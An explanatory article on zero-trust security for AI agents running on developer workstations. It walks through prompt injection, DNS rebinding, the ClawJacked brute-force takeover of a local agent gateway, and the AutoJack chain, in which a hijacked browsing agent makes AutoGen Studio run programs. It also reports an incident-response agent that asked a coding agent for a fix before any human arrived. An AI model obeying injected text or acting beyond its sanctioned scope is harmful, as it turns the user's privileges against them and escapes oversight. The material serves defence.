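# Zero-trust principles for AI agents on developer workstations and internal networks

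## What is zero trust, and what runs on a developer's machine?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks each request against identity and policy instead of granting access based on network location. It developed in large organisations during the 2000s and 2010s to replace the perimeter model, in which a firewall separates a trusted internal network from an untrusted internet. In 2026, AI developers and standards bodies adopted it for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell, files, a browser or an API (the interface through which one program uses another). Many agents run on developers' laptops, alongside source code, saved logins and connections to company systems. Much of the software around them still trusts connections from the same machine or network.

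### Why the perimeter model gave way

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), an account of Google's internal security redesign, compares the perimeter to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and a single guarded gate. Anyone who gets through the gate has ready access to what is inside. This worked well enough while all employees worked in company-owned buildings. It worked less well once staff carried laptops and phones home and companies moved their applications to cloud services, because the perimeter no longer enclosed the people and systems it was supposed to protect.

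The other weakness was that an intruder who got past the network perimeter could move from machine to machine with little to stop them, which security staff call lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-207, describes this as one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies.

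Objections to the perimeter predate both documents. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, argued publicly in 2004 against trusting connections based on where they came from. John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester, coined the name "zero trust" and published the model in 2010, according to the essay *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*. Google began redesigning its own security after Operation Aurora, a 2009 attack, according to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*.

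Google responded by removing its privileged network. It put its internal applications on the public internet behind an access proxy, a server that every request must pass through. A laptop in a Google office joins a network that reaches little more than the internet and a few basic services, so an engineer there has about the same access as one in a coffee shop. Access depends on the credentials of the device and the user.

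Checking those credentials properly takes a great deal of record-keeping. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up on the deployment, describes an inventory that drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. The system used this inventory to sort devices into tiers of trust. A laptop might need an encrypted disk, working management software and the latest security patches to qualify for a high tier. One that lacked a critical patch might be able to reach only the services that would repair it. The model therefore depends on the organisation knowing what it has, and organisations often don't know what agents they have. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide for security chiefs by Anthropic's deputy head of security, assumes that some employee has already connected an agent to something without telling anyone.

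### The tenets, and one request followed through

Rose and colleagues asked organisations to assume that an attacker is already present on the network, and to treat their own network as no more trustworthy than anyone else's. They set out seven tenets, which in plain words are these:

1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same security wherever it comes from. A place on the company's network earns nothing.
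3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do the job. Permission to use one resource does not open another.
4. Policy is dynamic. It weighs who is asking, with what software, from a device in what state, and in what circumstances.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of every device it owns or works with, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (deciding what they may do) come before access, and may recur while access lasts.
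7. The organisation collects what it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses the results to improve its policies.

The paper calls these principles an ideal that an organisation may not be able to implement entirely in pure form. It limits them to work inside an organisation or with its partners, since a company cannot impose its internal policies on the general public.

In a zero-trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path carries out the decision. Ward and Beyer illustrate this with an engineer opening Google's code review application. The request goes to the access proxy, and the laptop presents a certificate that identifies the device. The proxy does not recognise the user, so it redirects the engineer to a sign-on page. The engineer logs in with two factors, receives a short-lived token and returns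 to the proxy, which now has evidence about both the device and the engineer.

A component called the Access Control Engine then checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group and has a sufficient trust level, and that the laptop is a managed device in good standing and also has a sufficient trust level. The proxy forwards the request to the application if all four conditions hold and refuses it otherwise. In NIST's terms, the engine is the decision point and the proxy is the enforcement point.

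Google repeats the checks on every request. In the comparable example in SP 800-207, an employee's laptop connects to a human resources database, and access is approved by session. The decision point approves a connection, has an encrypted channel opened to a gateway in front of the database, and closes the channel when the work ends or something goes wrong. The difference matters for agents because they can take many actions within one approved session.

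An enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond it, however often the checks run. Rose and colleagues called the area beyond it the implicit trust zone and compared it to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same screening and nobody checks them again. They therefore wanted the zone to be as small as possible.

None of Google's four checks covers the program that sent the request. A certificate and a token establish that the laptop is the engineer's and that the engineer signed in, so any software that can use both can pass as the engineer. SP 800-207 does allow the application to be considered, because its "subject" can be a combination of user, application and device. In one variant, a company runs approved applications in sealed compartments on each laptop, and the enforcement point refuses requests from everything else there. Someone then has to maintain those compartments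 on every machine.

### Agents, agent servers and the connections between them

The part of an agent that runs on a laptop is usually the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions and tools. The model itself can run in a provider's data centre. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a local harness may run shell commands, operate the browser and change files on the machine, while prompts and tool results travel to the provider. A harness does not inherently isolate the agent from the rest of the laptop, so any isolation has to come from the execution environment and the controls around it.

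An agent server is any listening process that controls an agent or offers it tools. A listening process holds open a numbered port that other programs can connect to. One common type of agent server is a gateway, which takes messages from a chat application or a control page and passes them to an agent. Another is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and use external tools and data sources.

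*Transports* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) defines two standard transports for MCP. With stdio, the agent's software launches the server as a child process and communicates with it through the child's standard input and output, in effect a private pipe. With Streamable HTTP, the server waits for connections like a web server. The pipe largely establishes who is calling, because the parent process holds the other end, but an HTTP server must identify its callers some other way. For this, MCP relies mainly on OAuth, an established standard for issuing access tokens, as noted in the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

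A July 2026 revision brought MCP closer to the per-request model. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed the protocol-level session, so each request now carries its version, client identity and capabilities. Over HTTP, clients also copy selected fields into the headers, where an intermediary can read them without parsing the message. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification treats the body as authoritative and requires the transport to define how requests with mismatched headers are rejected. An enforcement point in front of an MCP server can therefore see which tool each request calls and decide whether to allow it. The client identity is only a name and version number that the client reports, so proof of identity has to come from another source, such as a token.

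Developers often run such servers on localhost, also called loopback, the address a machine uses to reach itself. Other computers cannot connect to a server that listens only on localhost, so many tools have treated it as safe without a password. But the address identifies the machine, not the program that is connecting. Any process on the laptop can connect, and under some conditions a web page in the browser can also reach the server with a request.

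Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction, which can lead the agent to misuse access it legitimately holds. The text may be in an email, a web page or a file in a code repository. Clinton wrote that models are getting better at resisting these attacks, but that some still succeed.

A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a compiler may write to a company's billing file to record usage. A user who may not touch the file tells the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills without anyone breaking the permission system. An agent under prompt injection is in the same position as the compiler. As McKerchar put it in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, the agent follows the attacker's instructions with the user's privileges, and the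 user never sees the attack. An agent server can also be a confused deputy if it holds a token for a company system and uses it for whoever connects.

### An example machine

A developer's laptop might have a browser, a coding agent, an agent gateway, a file of cloud credentials in the home folder, and one MCP server, which uses HTTP and gives agents access to the company's issue tracker. It might also have a client for a mesh network, an encrypted private network that links enrolled devices directly wherever they are. As is usual, all these programs run under the developer's account without a sandbox.

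| Part | Who or what can get at it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The developer; web pages run inside it, within the browser's limits | Every site where the developer is signed in, such as email, the code host and the cloud console; servers on localhost and on the mesh |
| Coding agent | The developer, through a terminal or editor; the authors of any text it reads, through prompt injection | Any command the developer could type, the developer's files, and the internet |
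| Agent gateway | Any program that can connect to its port, unless it checks callers | The agents it controls and whatever they can reach; its stored tokens for chat accounts and the model provider |
| MCP server over HTTP | Any program that can connect to its port, unless it checks callers | The issue tracker, through a stored token; the developer's files |
| Cloud credentials | Any program running under the developer's account | Whatever the developer's cloud role allows, potentially from any machine, until the credentials expire or someone revokes them |
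| Mesh network client | Programs on the laptop; other enrolled devices, as far as the mesh's rules permit | Test servers, databases and colleagues' machines on the mesh |

The rows are less separate than they look, because desktop operating systems mainly protect one user's files from other users. They do much less to stop one of a user's programs from opening another's files, apart from measures such as permission prompts for certain folders and sandboxes for certain applications. The MCP server needs only the issue tracker, but its process can open the cloud credentials. The coding agent can open them too, although nobody decided that it should have them. According to Clinton, an agent could therefore delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or the command-line tool for the company's cloud.

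OpenAI offers three measures for a deployment like this. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations open to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can cause before an independent person or system must make another decision. For the coding agent on this laptop, the reachable surface is nearly everything in the table. If the developer's cloud role permits deletion and nothing requires a second approval, the maximum completed effect could be the loss of a production database.

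A company that had copied BeyondCorp faithfully would see nothing wrong when a hijacked agent sent a request through a developer's browser. The laptop is managed and patched, the developer has signed in, and the request carries the right certificate and token. The inside of the laptop is what NIST calls an implicit trust zone, where everything is trusted because of an earlier check, and it now contains software that takes instructions from text written by strangers.

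### Zero trust restated for agents

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) is the most prominent attempt to adapt the approach. It keeps the familiar principles, including the assumption that a breach has already occurred, and adds requirements for agents, such as cryptographic identities, permissions limited to a task and protection of the agent's memory against tampering. The guide sorts its controls into three tiers, whose names differ between sources. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, and the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* call them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, as does a sentence that Pomerium quotes from the guide.

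According to Pomerium, Foundation is the minimum and is enough on its own only for small teams. It requires a cryptographically verifiable identity for the agent, short-lived tokens, and a rule that denies anything policy does not explicitly allow. Enterprise, the level most organisations should aim for, adds a separate sandbox for each agent and mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. Advanced, for settings where a breach would be severe, adds hardware protection for the agent's identity and requires new authorisation for every action.

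The example laptop would probably fail the lowest tier. The guide no longer accepts static API keys as a starting point, and a credentials file in a home folder often contains them. For isolation, the guide relies on each service to accept connections only from callers named in its policy, and treats network segmentation as a backstop. A gateway that accepts commands from anything on localhost does not meet that standard.

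The guide also promotes "least agency", an idea that the security organisation OWASP championed earlier. Least privilege limits what a program can access, while least agency also limits how much it may decide for itself. For example, if an agent needs facts from a database, the practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber recommends letting it fill in the blanks in a fixed query rather than write any query it likes.

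How much of this is new is disputed. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticised the guide for citing no sources and for a history that jumps from a 1994 doctoral thesis to NIST in 2020. It also argued that zero trust needed no rewrite, since least agency is only least privilege extended to software that can act on its own. This view has textual support, since Rose and colleagues had already counted applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that request access.

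The harder problem is that least privilege requires someone to know in advance what the job involves. Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when it is deployed. Clinton reports an example of this difficulty from inside Anthropic. In November 2025 the company moved an incident-response agent to a newer model without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause and, before any human had arrived, messaged a coding agent to ask for a fix. The outcome was harmless because a person had to review the change before it reached production. Clinton concluded that organisations should limit what agents can access and do, rather than rely on what they believe today's model can't do.

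On the example laptop, this leaves two questions that need different remedies. The first is which programs, web pages and other machines may connect to the gateway or the MCP server and give the agent orders. Authentication at the port addresses that. The second is what the agent may reach once it is running, including the credentials file, the browser's logins and the mesh. Even a gateway with perfect authentication will pass along the developer's request to read a web page, and if that page contains an injection, the agent can then open the credentials file. Confining the agent to one project folder would keep it away from the credentials, but a stranger who found the gateway's port open could still tell the agent to rewrite the project.

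## Why can a web page reach a server that listens only on localhost?

A web page can reach a server that listens only on localhost because the browser runs the page's scripts on the developer's own machine. If a script connects to localhost, the connection comes from that machine, and a server that trusts local connections will accept it. Browsers limit what a page may do to other servers, but the limits are looser than the makers of many local tools assumed.

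### What the same-origin policy leaves open

The main limit is the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web page. For example, the policy prevents a news site from reading the email open in the next tab. It also applies between a public website and a server on localhost, because they have different origins.

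However, the policy mostly controls reading. Web pages have always been able to load images from other sites and submit forms to them, and browsers still send simple requests like these without first checking whether the receiving server allows them. The browser then stops the page's script from reading the response, but the request may already have changed something on the server. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference article for web developers, gives the example of a site that makes a visitor's browser change the settings of their home router. This kind of attack, called cross-site request forgery, works without the attacker seeing the router's reply.

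Browsers are stricter about requests that an ordinary link, image or form could not produce, such as those with unusual headers. Before sending one to another origin, the browser sends a preliminary request, called a preflight, to check whether the server allows such requests from the page's origin. If it doesn't, the browser never sends the real request. A correct call to a current MCP server includes MCP-specific headers, so it needs a preflight. A page therefore can't simply call the issue-tracker server on the example laptop unless that server allows requests from the page's origin.

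A WebSocket is a connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions, which suits a gateway that streams an agent's replies to a control page. Browsers don't send a preflight request before opening a WebSocket, and they have traditionally let a page open one to any origin and read what comes back. They attach an Origin header that identifies the site the page came from, but the server is responsible for checking it.

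### DNS rebinding

DNS rebinding defeats the same-origin policy by changing the machine that a name refers to. DNS translates names into numerical addresses, and whoever owns a name controls which address it translates to. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026), a master's thesis at Radboud University, describes how the attack works. A victim opens the attacker's site, and the attacker's DNS server returns the site's real address with an instruction to remember it only briefly. When the page later contacts the same name, the DNS server returns a private or loopback address.

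The browser now connects to a server on the victim's machine or network. The scheme, host and port have not changed, so the browser treats that server as part of the attacker's site. The page can therefore send the server any kind of request without a preflight and read the replies.

The technique is much older than AI agents. In 2017, as van Ieperen recounts, Tavis Ormandy found that a web page could use it to reconfigure the Transmission file-sharing program and run commands on the user's computer. Agent servers have had the same flaw, and they are built to carry out instructions.

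### ClawJacked: a password that local callers could guess freely

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that developers run on their own machines and connect to their chat applications, calendars and development tools. Its gateway is a WebSocket server that listens on localhost by default. It also controls "nodes", paired devices such as a Mac or a phone.

In February 2026, Luz (2026), in *OpenClaw Vulnerability*, described how any website a developer visited could take over the agent. Luz leads research at the security company Oasis Security, and the flaw became known as ClawJacked. The attack needed no plugin and no DNS rebinding, because a page could open a WebSocket to the gateway directly. The gateway did require a password or a token. But it relaxed its rules for connections from localhost in ways that made a password easy to defeat:

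- It set no limit on password guesses. The rate limiter exempted loopback connections entirely.
- It did not log failed guesses, so the developer had no record of an attack in progress.
- It approved new devices automatically. From anywhere else, the user had to confirm each pairing.

The public record of the flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), adds that attackers could bypass the gateway's origin checks on loopback deployments. (A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw.)

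These concessions would make sense if only the developer's own tools could connect from localhost. The command-line client, the Mac application and the control page all connect this way, and repeated prompts would be a nuisance. Luz suggests that the designers probably did not think of a third party's page running in the developer's browser. In zero-trust terms, the gateway used network location to decide how carefully to check identity.

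In Oasis's laboratory, a script in a browser sustained hundreds of password guesses per second. Once it had the password, it could read the gateway's configuration and logs, list the paired devices and talk to the agent. For a developer with typical integrations, Luz considers this equivalent to a full compromise of the workstation, since the agent could search private messages or run shell commands on a paired device. Luz describes a working demonstration but doesn't report any attacks on real users. The OpenClaw team rated the flaw high severity and released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25.

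#### Why a random token survives the same attack

At 500 guesses per second, a round figure for "hundreds", trying every password in a list of 100,000 likely ones takes a little over three minutes. A list of ten million takes about five and a half hours, which is feasible if the developer leaves the tab open overnight.

OpenClaw can use a token, a long random string, instead of a password. A token with 128 random bits, a common length for such secrets, has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At 500 guesses per second, an attacker would need about 10<sup>28</sup> years on average to find the right one. A script that guessed a million times faster would still need about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

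Randomness matters more than length here. Eight random lowercase letters have 26<sup>8</sup> combinations, about 209 billion, so guessing the right one could take up to 13 years at this rate. The password "sunshine" also has eight lowercase letters, but an attacker would guess it almost at once because it appears near the top of lists of common passwords.

Limiting the rate of guesses only partly protects a weak password. At ten guesses per minute, trying the list of 100,000 would take a week instead of three minutes, and someone could notice the failed attempts in a log. But an attacker who started with the ten most common passwords would still guess any of them within the first minute.

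### The same omission across MCP software

ClawJacked was a flaw in one product. A series of flaws in MCP software shows the same assumption spreading through shared code.

The most severe flaw, CVE-2025-49596, was in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. The tool consists of a page in the browser and a proxy on the developer's machine, and the proxy can start other programs. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) explains that versions below 0.14.1 had no authentication between the page and the proxy, so a malicious site could send requests to the proxy and run commands on the machine. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

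Sources differ on how the page reached the proxy. Docker blames browsers for treating 0.0.0.0, an address that normally means "unspecified", as localhost. Van Ieperen lists the flaw among DNS rebinding attacks. In either case, requiring callers to supply a secret would have blocked the page's requests to the proxy.

The next flaws were in the official software development kits (SDKs) for building MCP servers. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), the TypeScript SDK included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default. A developer who ran an HTTP server on localhost without authentication, and did not turn the protection on, exposed every tool on that server to any website. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) describes the same default in the Python SDK, and the security company Mondoo's vulnerability database describes it in the Go SDK.

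The Java SDK did not validate the Origin header before version 1.0.0, which Mondoo notes violated the MCP specification. Rapid7, another security company, lists a missing check in both the Rust and Ruby SDKs. Microsoft's Playwright MCP, a server that lets agents operate a browser, had the same problem, according to *CVE-2025-9611* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

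| Software | What was missing | First repaired version | Behaviour after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector | Authentication between the page and the local proxy | 0.14.1 | The proxy authenticates the page |
| TypeScript SDK | Rebinding protection, present but off | 1.24.0 | On by default for localhost servers made with the SDK's helper for the Express web framework |
| Python SDK | Rebinding protection, present but off | 1.23.0 | On by default for localhost servers made with FastMCP, the SDK's simpler interface |
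| Go SDK | Rebinding protection, present but off | 1.4.0 | On by default for localhost servers |
| Java SDK | Origin check | 1.0.0 | Checks Origin |
| Rust SDK | Host check | 1.4.0 | Checks Host |
| Ruby SDK | Host and Origin checks | 0.23.0 | Checks both |
| Playwright MCP | Origin check | 0.0.40 | Checks Origin |

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification required servers to validate the Origin header on every incoming connection. The TypeScript and Python advisories followed in December. In between, a developer could build a server with an official SDK and its default settings that violated this requirement.

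The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also specified that a server must refuse a request with HTTP status 403 (Forbidden) if its Origin header is present but invalid. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, keeps these rules. It strongly recommends that local servers listen only on localhost and that servers authenticate all connections. Authentication protects against more kinds of caller than the Origin check does, but MCP does not require it.

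The new defaults don't cover every server. According to GitLab's entries, developers with custom Express configurations, or with Python servers built on the lower-level components, must still set up the protection themselves. An existing server also doesn't get the fix until someone rebuilds it with the repaired SDK.

One later fix protects developers only if they configure it. According to Rapid7's record of CVE-2026-11624, version 0.25.0 of an MCP server let users specify which hosts to accept, in addition to an existing list of allowed origins. Both lists accept everything by default to avoid breaking existing installations, and the server prints a warning when it starts.

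### What Host and Origin checks can establish

A local server can use two headers, which scripts on a page cannot forge, to help recognise a request from a hostile page. The Host header contains the name of the server the client is addressing. The Origin header, when present, contains the origin of the page that made the request.

jgrandja (2025), a reviewer in a GitHub discussion of MCP code, argued that the specification had chosen the wrong header. Some requests carry no Origin, while DNS rebinding always leaves the attacker's domain in the Host header, so a server that accepts only its own local names will refuse the request. This is right about rebinding. The Host check does nothing, however, against a page that addresses localhost openly, as in ClawJacked. There the Host header is correct, and only the Origin header gives the page away.

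| How the request arrives | Host header | Origin header | Check that refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page opens a WebSocket to localhost | localhost | The visited site | Origin |
| A page sends localhost a simple request | localhost | The visited site, or absent | Origin, when present |
| A page uses DNS rebinding | The attacker's domain | The attacker's domain, or absent | Host; also Origin, when present |
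| A program on the laptop connects | Anything the program writes | Usually absent | Neither |

A server therefore needs to check both the Host and Origin headers, as the documentation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) TypeScript SDK recommends. Even then, a simple request with a correct Host and no Origin can pass. Browsers omit Origin from many GET requests, which are meant only to fetch something, such as an image, so a server should never change anything or start a program in response to one. MCP's July 2026 revision reduces the problem by removing the protocol's last GET endpoint. Clients now send every message as a POST request, and browsers attach an Origin to those.

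A server that checks the Origin header has to compare the whole value exactly. Van Ieperen cites ASUS driver software that looked for the company's domain anywhere in the Origin, so an attacker could pass the check with a longer domain name that contained it. A researcher combined this flaw with other weaknesses to run code on users' machines.

These checks take little effort, and they stop a hostile page before it can try a password, as a strict Origin check would have done in ClawJacked. But the headers are reliable only because browsers write them. According to the TypeScript SDK's documentation, requests without an Origin header pass the check, since non-browser MCP clients do not send one. A server that refused these requests would lock out the coding agents it was built for, so it needs a credential to tell wanted programs from unwanted ones.

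### Authentication on every path

A web page on another site cannot obtain a random token that the gateway shares only with its own clients. This holds whether the page sends a simple request, opens a WebSocket or uses DNS rebinding, so authentication covers cases that the header checks miss. The advisories for the TypeScript, Python and Go SDKs concern only servers that run without authentication.

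Most of the repair work is removing exceptions to security checks. The OpenClaw gateway had authentication, but its exemptions for loopback connections made a human-chosen password ineffective. Every route into a server needs the same authentication check, including HTTP endpoints, WebSockets, device pairing and any debugging interface. Limits on failed attempts must also apply regardless of the caller's address, partly because a proxy on the same machine can make remote callers look local.

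A server that relies on a login cookie may accept a forged request as the developer's own, because browsers attach cookies to requests automatically and, under some settings, do so even when another site triggered the request. A token that the client must explicitly add to each request does not have this weakness.

Someone also has to deliver the token to each legitimate client, and many tools skipped authentication to avoid that step. If the gateway on the example laptop writes its token to a file in the home folder, the coding agent and the control page can be set up to use it. Web pages cannot read the file, but every other program running under the developer's account can.

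If only one client needs a server, the stdio transport avoids the problem by opening no port. According to GitLab's and Mondoo's entries for the three SDKs with disabled protection, servers using stdio are unaffected. Docker recommends stdio for the same reason, though it is also promoting its own gateway product. Stdio does not suit a server that several clients share, or a gateway with a control page in the browser.

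### The browsers' Local Network Access permission

Browser makers have been adding a defence, Local Network Access, that does not depend on each local server's developer. It divides addresses into three groups: public, local (such as a printer on the home network) and loopback. The browser asks the user for permission when a page from a public site tries to contact a local or loopback address, or when a page from a local site, such as a company intranet, tries to contact loopback. According to MDN, only pages loaded securely can get permission, and requests from other pages fail.

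An earlier scheme, Private Network Access, required the local device to opt in by answering a preflight request. Van Ieperen reports that it caused compatibility problems and could not stop a website from connecting to a local program that cooperated with it. In June 2025, researchers disclosed that Meta and Yandex had used this kind of cooperation to link people's web browsing to apps on their Android phones through localhost connections. Days later, Chrome announced that it would ship the new permission, which lets the user decide whether a site may connect.

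The permission guards against DNS rebinding because the browser checks the IP address it is about to contact, not only the domain name. Van Ieperen concludes that the prompts effectively mitigate traditional rebinding attacks.

#### Which browsers have it

Chrome began to restrict local requests in version 142. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) record that version 145 split the permission in two, one for the local network and one for loopback, and that version 147 extended it to WebSockets. ClawJacked came before that extension, in February 2026. Chrome had been asking permission for ordinary local requests for months by then, but a page could still open a WebSocket to localhost without a permission prompt.

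The team behind Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, postponed the WebSocket restriction several times after talks with affected developers, according to engineer Hubert Chao in the discussion of the project's *Intent to Ship* notice (2026). About 0.1% of page loads involved a WebSocket to a local or loopback address.

According to Microsoft, Edge has enabled the permission by default since version 143. Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets* (2026), a guide from a maker of network-testing software, confirms that the WebSocket restriction also applies in Edge, Brave and Opera, which share Chromium's code.

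Firefox followed in the summer. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual desktop rollout in versions 151 to 153, with Android to come later. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that the permission was on by default for desktop users in version 153 and covered WebSockets from version 154. MDN's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) and *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026) give their release dates as 21 July and 18 August.

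Safari is the exception. In June 2025, Gower (2025) opened a task, *Enable Local Network Access by default*, to turn the permission on in WebKit, Safari's engine. More than a year later, Gower (2026) was still adding the basic check in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, with a placeholder permission used only for tests.

| Browser | Asks before a public page contacts localhost | Covers WebSockets |
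|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes, since version 142 (October 2025) | Yes, since version 147 (April 2026) |
| Edge | Yes, since version 143 | Yes, following Chromium 147 |
| Firefox on desktop | Yes, by default since version 153 (July 2026) | Yes, since version 154 (August 2026) |
| Safari | No; the check was still in development in July 2026 | No |

Safari partly prevents this by blocking pages loaded over HTTPS from contacting unencrypted servers on localhost, as part of a general rule against mixing secure and insecure content. Web developers have objected for years in the discussion under *Don't treat loopback addresses … as mixed content* (Mohanathas, 2017). Several pointed out that the rule does not apply to pages loaded over plain HTTP, so an attacker can avoid it by serving the page that way.

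#### What the permission leaves uncovered

Users have to judge a request they may not understand. According to QZ Tray, a printing tool that depends on such connections, Chrome's prompt states that a site wants to "Access other apps and services on this device", without naming them. In the 2018 Safari discussion, WebKit developer Alexey Proskuryakov objected to this kind of question, arguing that users could not know the reason for the request or its consequences.

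False alarms make it harder for users to judge whether to allow a request. Van Ieperen examined 45,000 websites and found many that contacted local addresses, mostly because of bot-detection scripts, developers' mistakes or attempts to reach an installed application. Users who often see the prompt on harmless sites may learn to click "allow" without reading it.

The permission is also broader than most legitimate uses need, because it covers all of loopback rather than one server. If a developer allows a label-printing site to reach the printing tool on the laptop, that site can also try to connect to the agent gateway and the MCP server. An attacker who later compromises the site inherits the permission. This violates Rose and colleagues' tenet that access to one resource should not open another, which is a good reason to keep authentication on each server.

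Some requests avoid the prompt. According to Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), Chrome does not apply the restrictions when a whole tab navigates to a local address. A link or redirect can therefore deliver a simple request to a local server, although the page that sent it cannot read the result. Chromium's developers are still closing smaller gaps, including one that Chrome Platform Status lists in Background Fetch, which lets downloads continue after the user leaves a page. A page served from localhost also needs no permission to contact another localhost port, so an unfamiliar web project that a developer previews locally can do the same.

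Companies can make some of these decisions for users. Chrome's policies let administrators allow or block the permission for particular sites, so a company could allow one internal tool and block everything else. Administrators can also reclassify address ranges as public, which Google suggests for certain VPN and proxy setups. Chrome then no longer prompts for any server in the range, and reclassifying all addresses turns the protection off. Google scheduled a separate temporary opt-out for removal in Chrome 152.

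On the example laptop, an up-to-date Chrome or Firefox would now ask the developer for permission before the ClawJacked page could make its first guess. The developer would still depend on the gateway's own checks if they used Safari, clicked "allow", or had installed a program that connected to the port without a browser.

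## Can an agent server trust other programs and files on the same machine?

An agent server cannot safely trust a program or file just because it is on the same machine. Any program on a laptop can usually connect to a loopback port, including one from a malicious package. Programs running under the same user account can usually read each other's files. Settings in a project folder can also run code, even if a stranger wrote them.

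### What a local connection reveals

When a program connects to a server on localhost, the server receives the loopback address, which every local caller shares, and a temporary port number, which the operating system assigns for that one connection, so neither identifies the program. A server could look up which process owns the connection through the operating system, but ordinary web frameworks don't, and the process may have exited before the lookup finishes.

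Loopback also doesn't restrict access by user account. If two people share a Linux machine, each can normally connect to a port the other has opened on localhost, even though neither can read the other's private files.

OpenClaw's optional Browser Relay extension opened a loopback endpoint that required no token until version 2026.2.1. According to NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, websites could connect to it, steal session cookies and run scripts in the user's other tabs. Without a token check, other programs on the machine could presumably have done the same.

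### Why programs under one account can read each other's secrets

macOS and Linux take their file permissions from Unix, which grew up on machines that many people shared. Its designers wanted to keep one person's files from another person. Every file has an owner and every process runs under an account, and the system compares the two when the process tries to open the file. It does not normally consider which program is asking. Windows has a different permission system, but for ordinary desktop programs the result is much the same.

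Any program a user runs can read a token file in that user's home folder. Moving the token to an environment variable may not help much on Linux, where a process can usually read the environment variables of other processes under the same account. Reading another process's memory is harder because macOS and many Linux distributions restrict it.

Credential stores differ in how they restrict access by other programs. The macOS Keychain can tie a secret to one application and prompt the user before another application reads it. The standard Windows mechanism by default decrypts a secret for any program running under the account that encrypted it, and an unlocked Linux keyring generally returns secrets to any program in the desktop session.

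### AutoJack: a browsing agent on the same machine

AutoGen Studio is an interface for prototyping agents, built on Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. According to its PyPI page, it is not meant for production use. In June 2026, Microsoft security researchers described a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio that they called AutoJack.

The attack targets a developer who runs AutoGen Studio and a web-browsing agent on the same machine. An attacker gets the agent to open a page, for example through a planted link or a prompt injection. A script on the page then connects to AutoGen Studio's MCP WebSocket on localhost and makes it start a program under the developer's account. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent built to summarise web pages visited a hostile address, and the calculator opened on the developer's desktop. The researchers reported no real attacks.

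Three weaknesses made this possible:

- The WebSocket relied on an Origin check that accepted localhost, on the assumption that only the developer's own pages would pass.
- The authentication layer skipped MCP connections because its designers expected the MCP code to check callers itself, which it never did. A developer who turned on login protected the rest of the application but not this endpoint.
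- The endpoint took the command to run from the request, with no list of permitted programs.

#### Why the Origin check failed

Microsoft considers an Origin check the right control for a person's browser. But the researchers argue that an agent's browsing tool is a process on the workstation, and that anything it loads inherits the machine's local identity.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with how browsers work. A headless browser, which runs without a window, normally names the visited site in the header, as a visible browser does. A strict check should therefore refuse a page from the attacker's domain, and Microsoft does not explain how the header came to match.

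The argument is much stronger for an agent's other tools. Many agents can run code, and a script that opens a WebSocket itself can pass an Origin check by forging the header, because only browsers enforce its contents. The check also passes when the hostile page comes from localhost, as it might when an agent previews a project it has just downloaded.

#### The repairs, and who was exposed

The maintainers changed AutoGen Studio's server to store the command in advance under a single-use session ID instead of taking it from the WebSocket request. The server refuses any connection whose ID it doesn't recognise. MCP connections now go through the normal authentication too. Authentication matters more against other local programs, but it depends on the developer's configuration because AutoGen Studio can run without a login. Microsoft also recommends a list of permitted executables for any tool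 that starts MCP servers.

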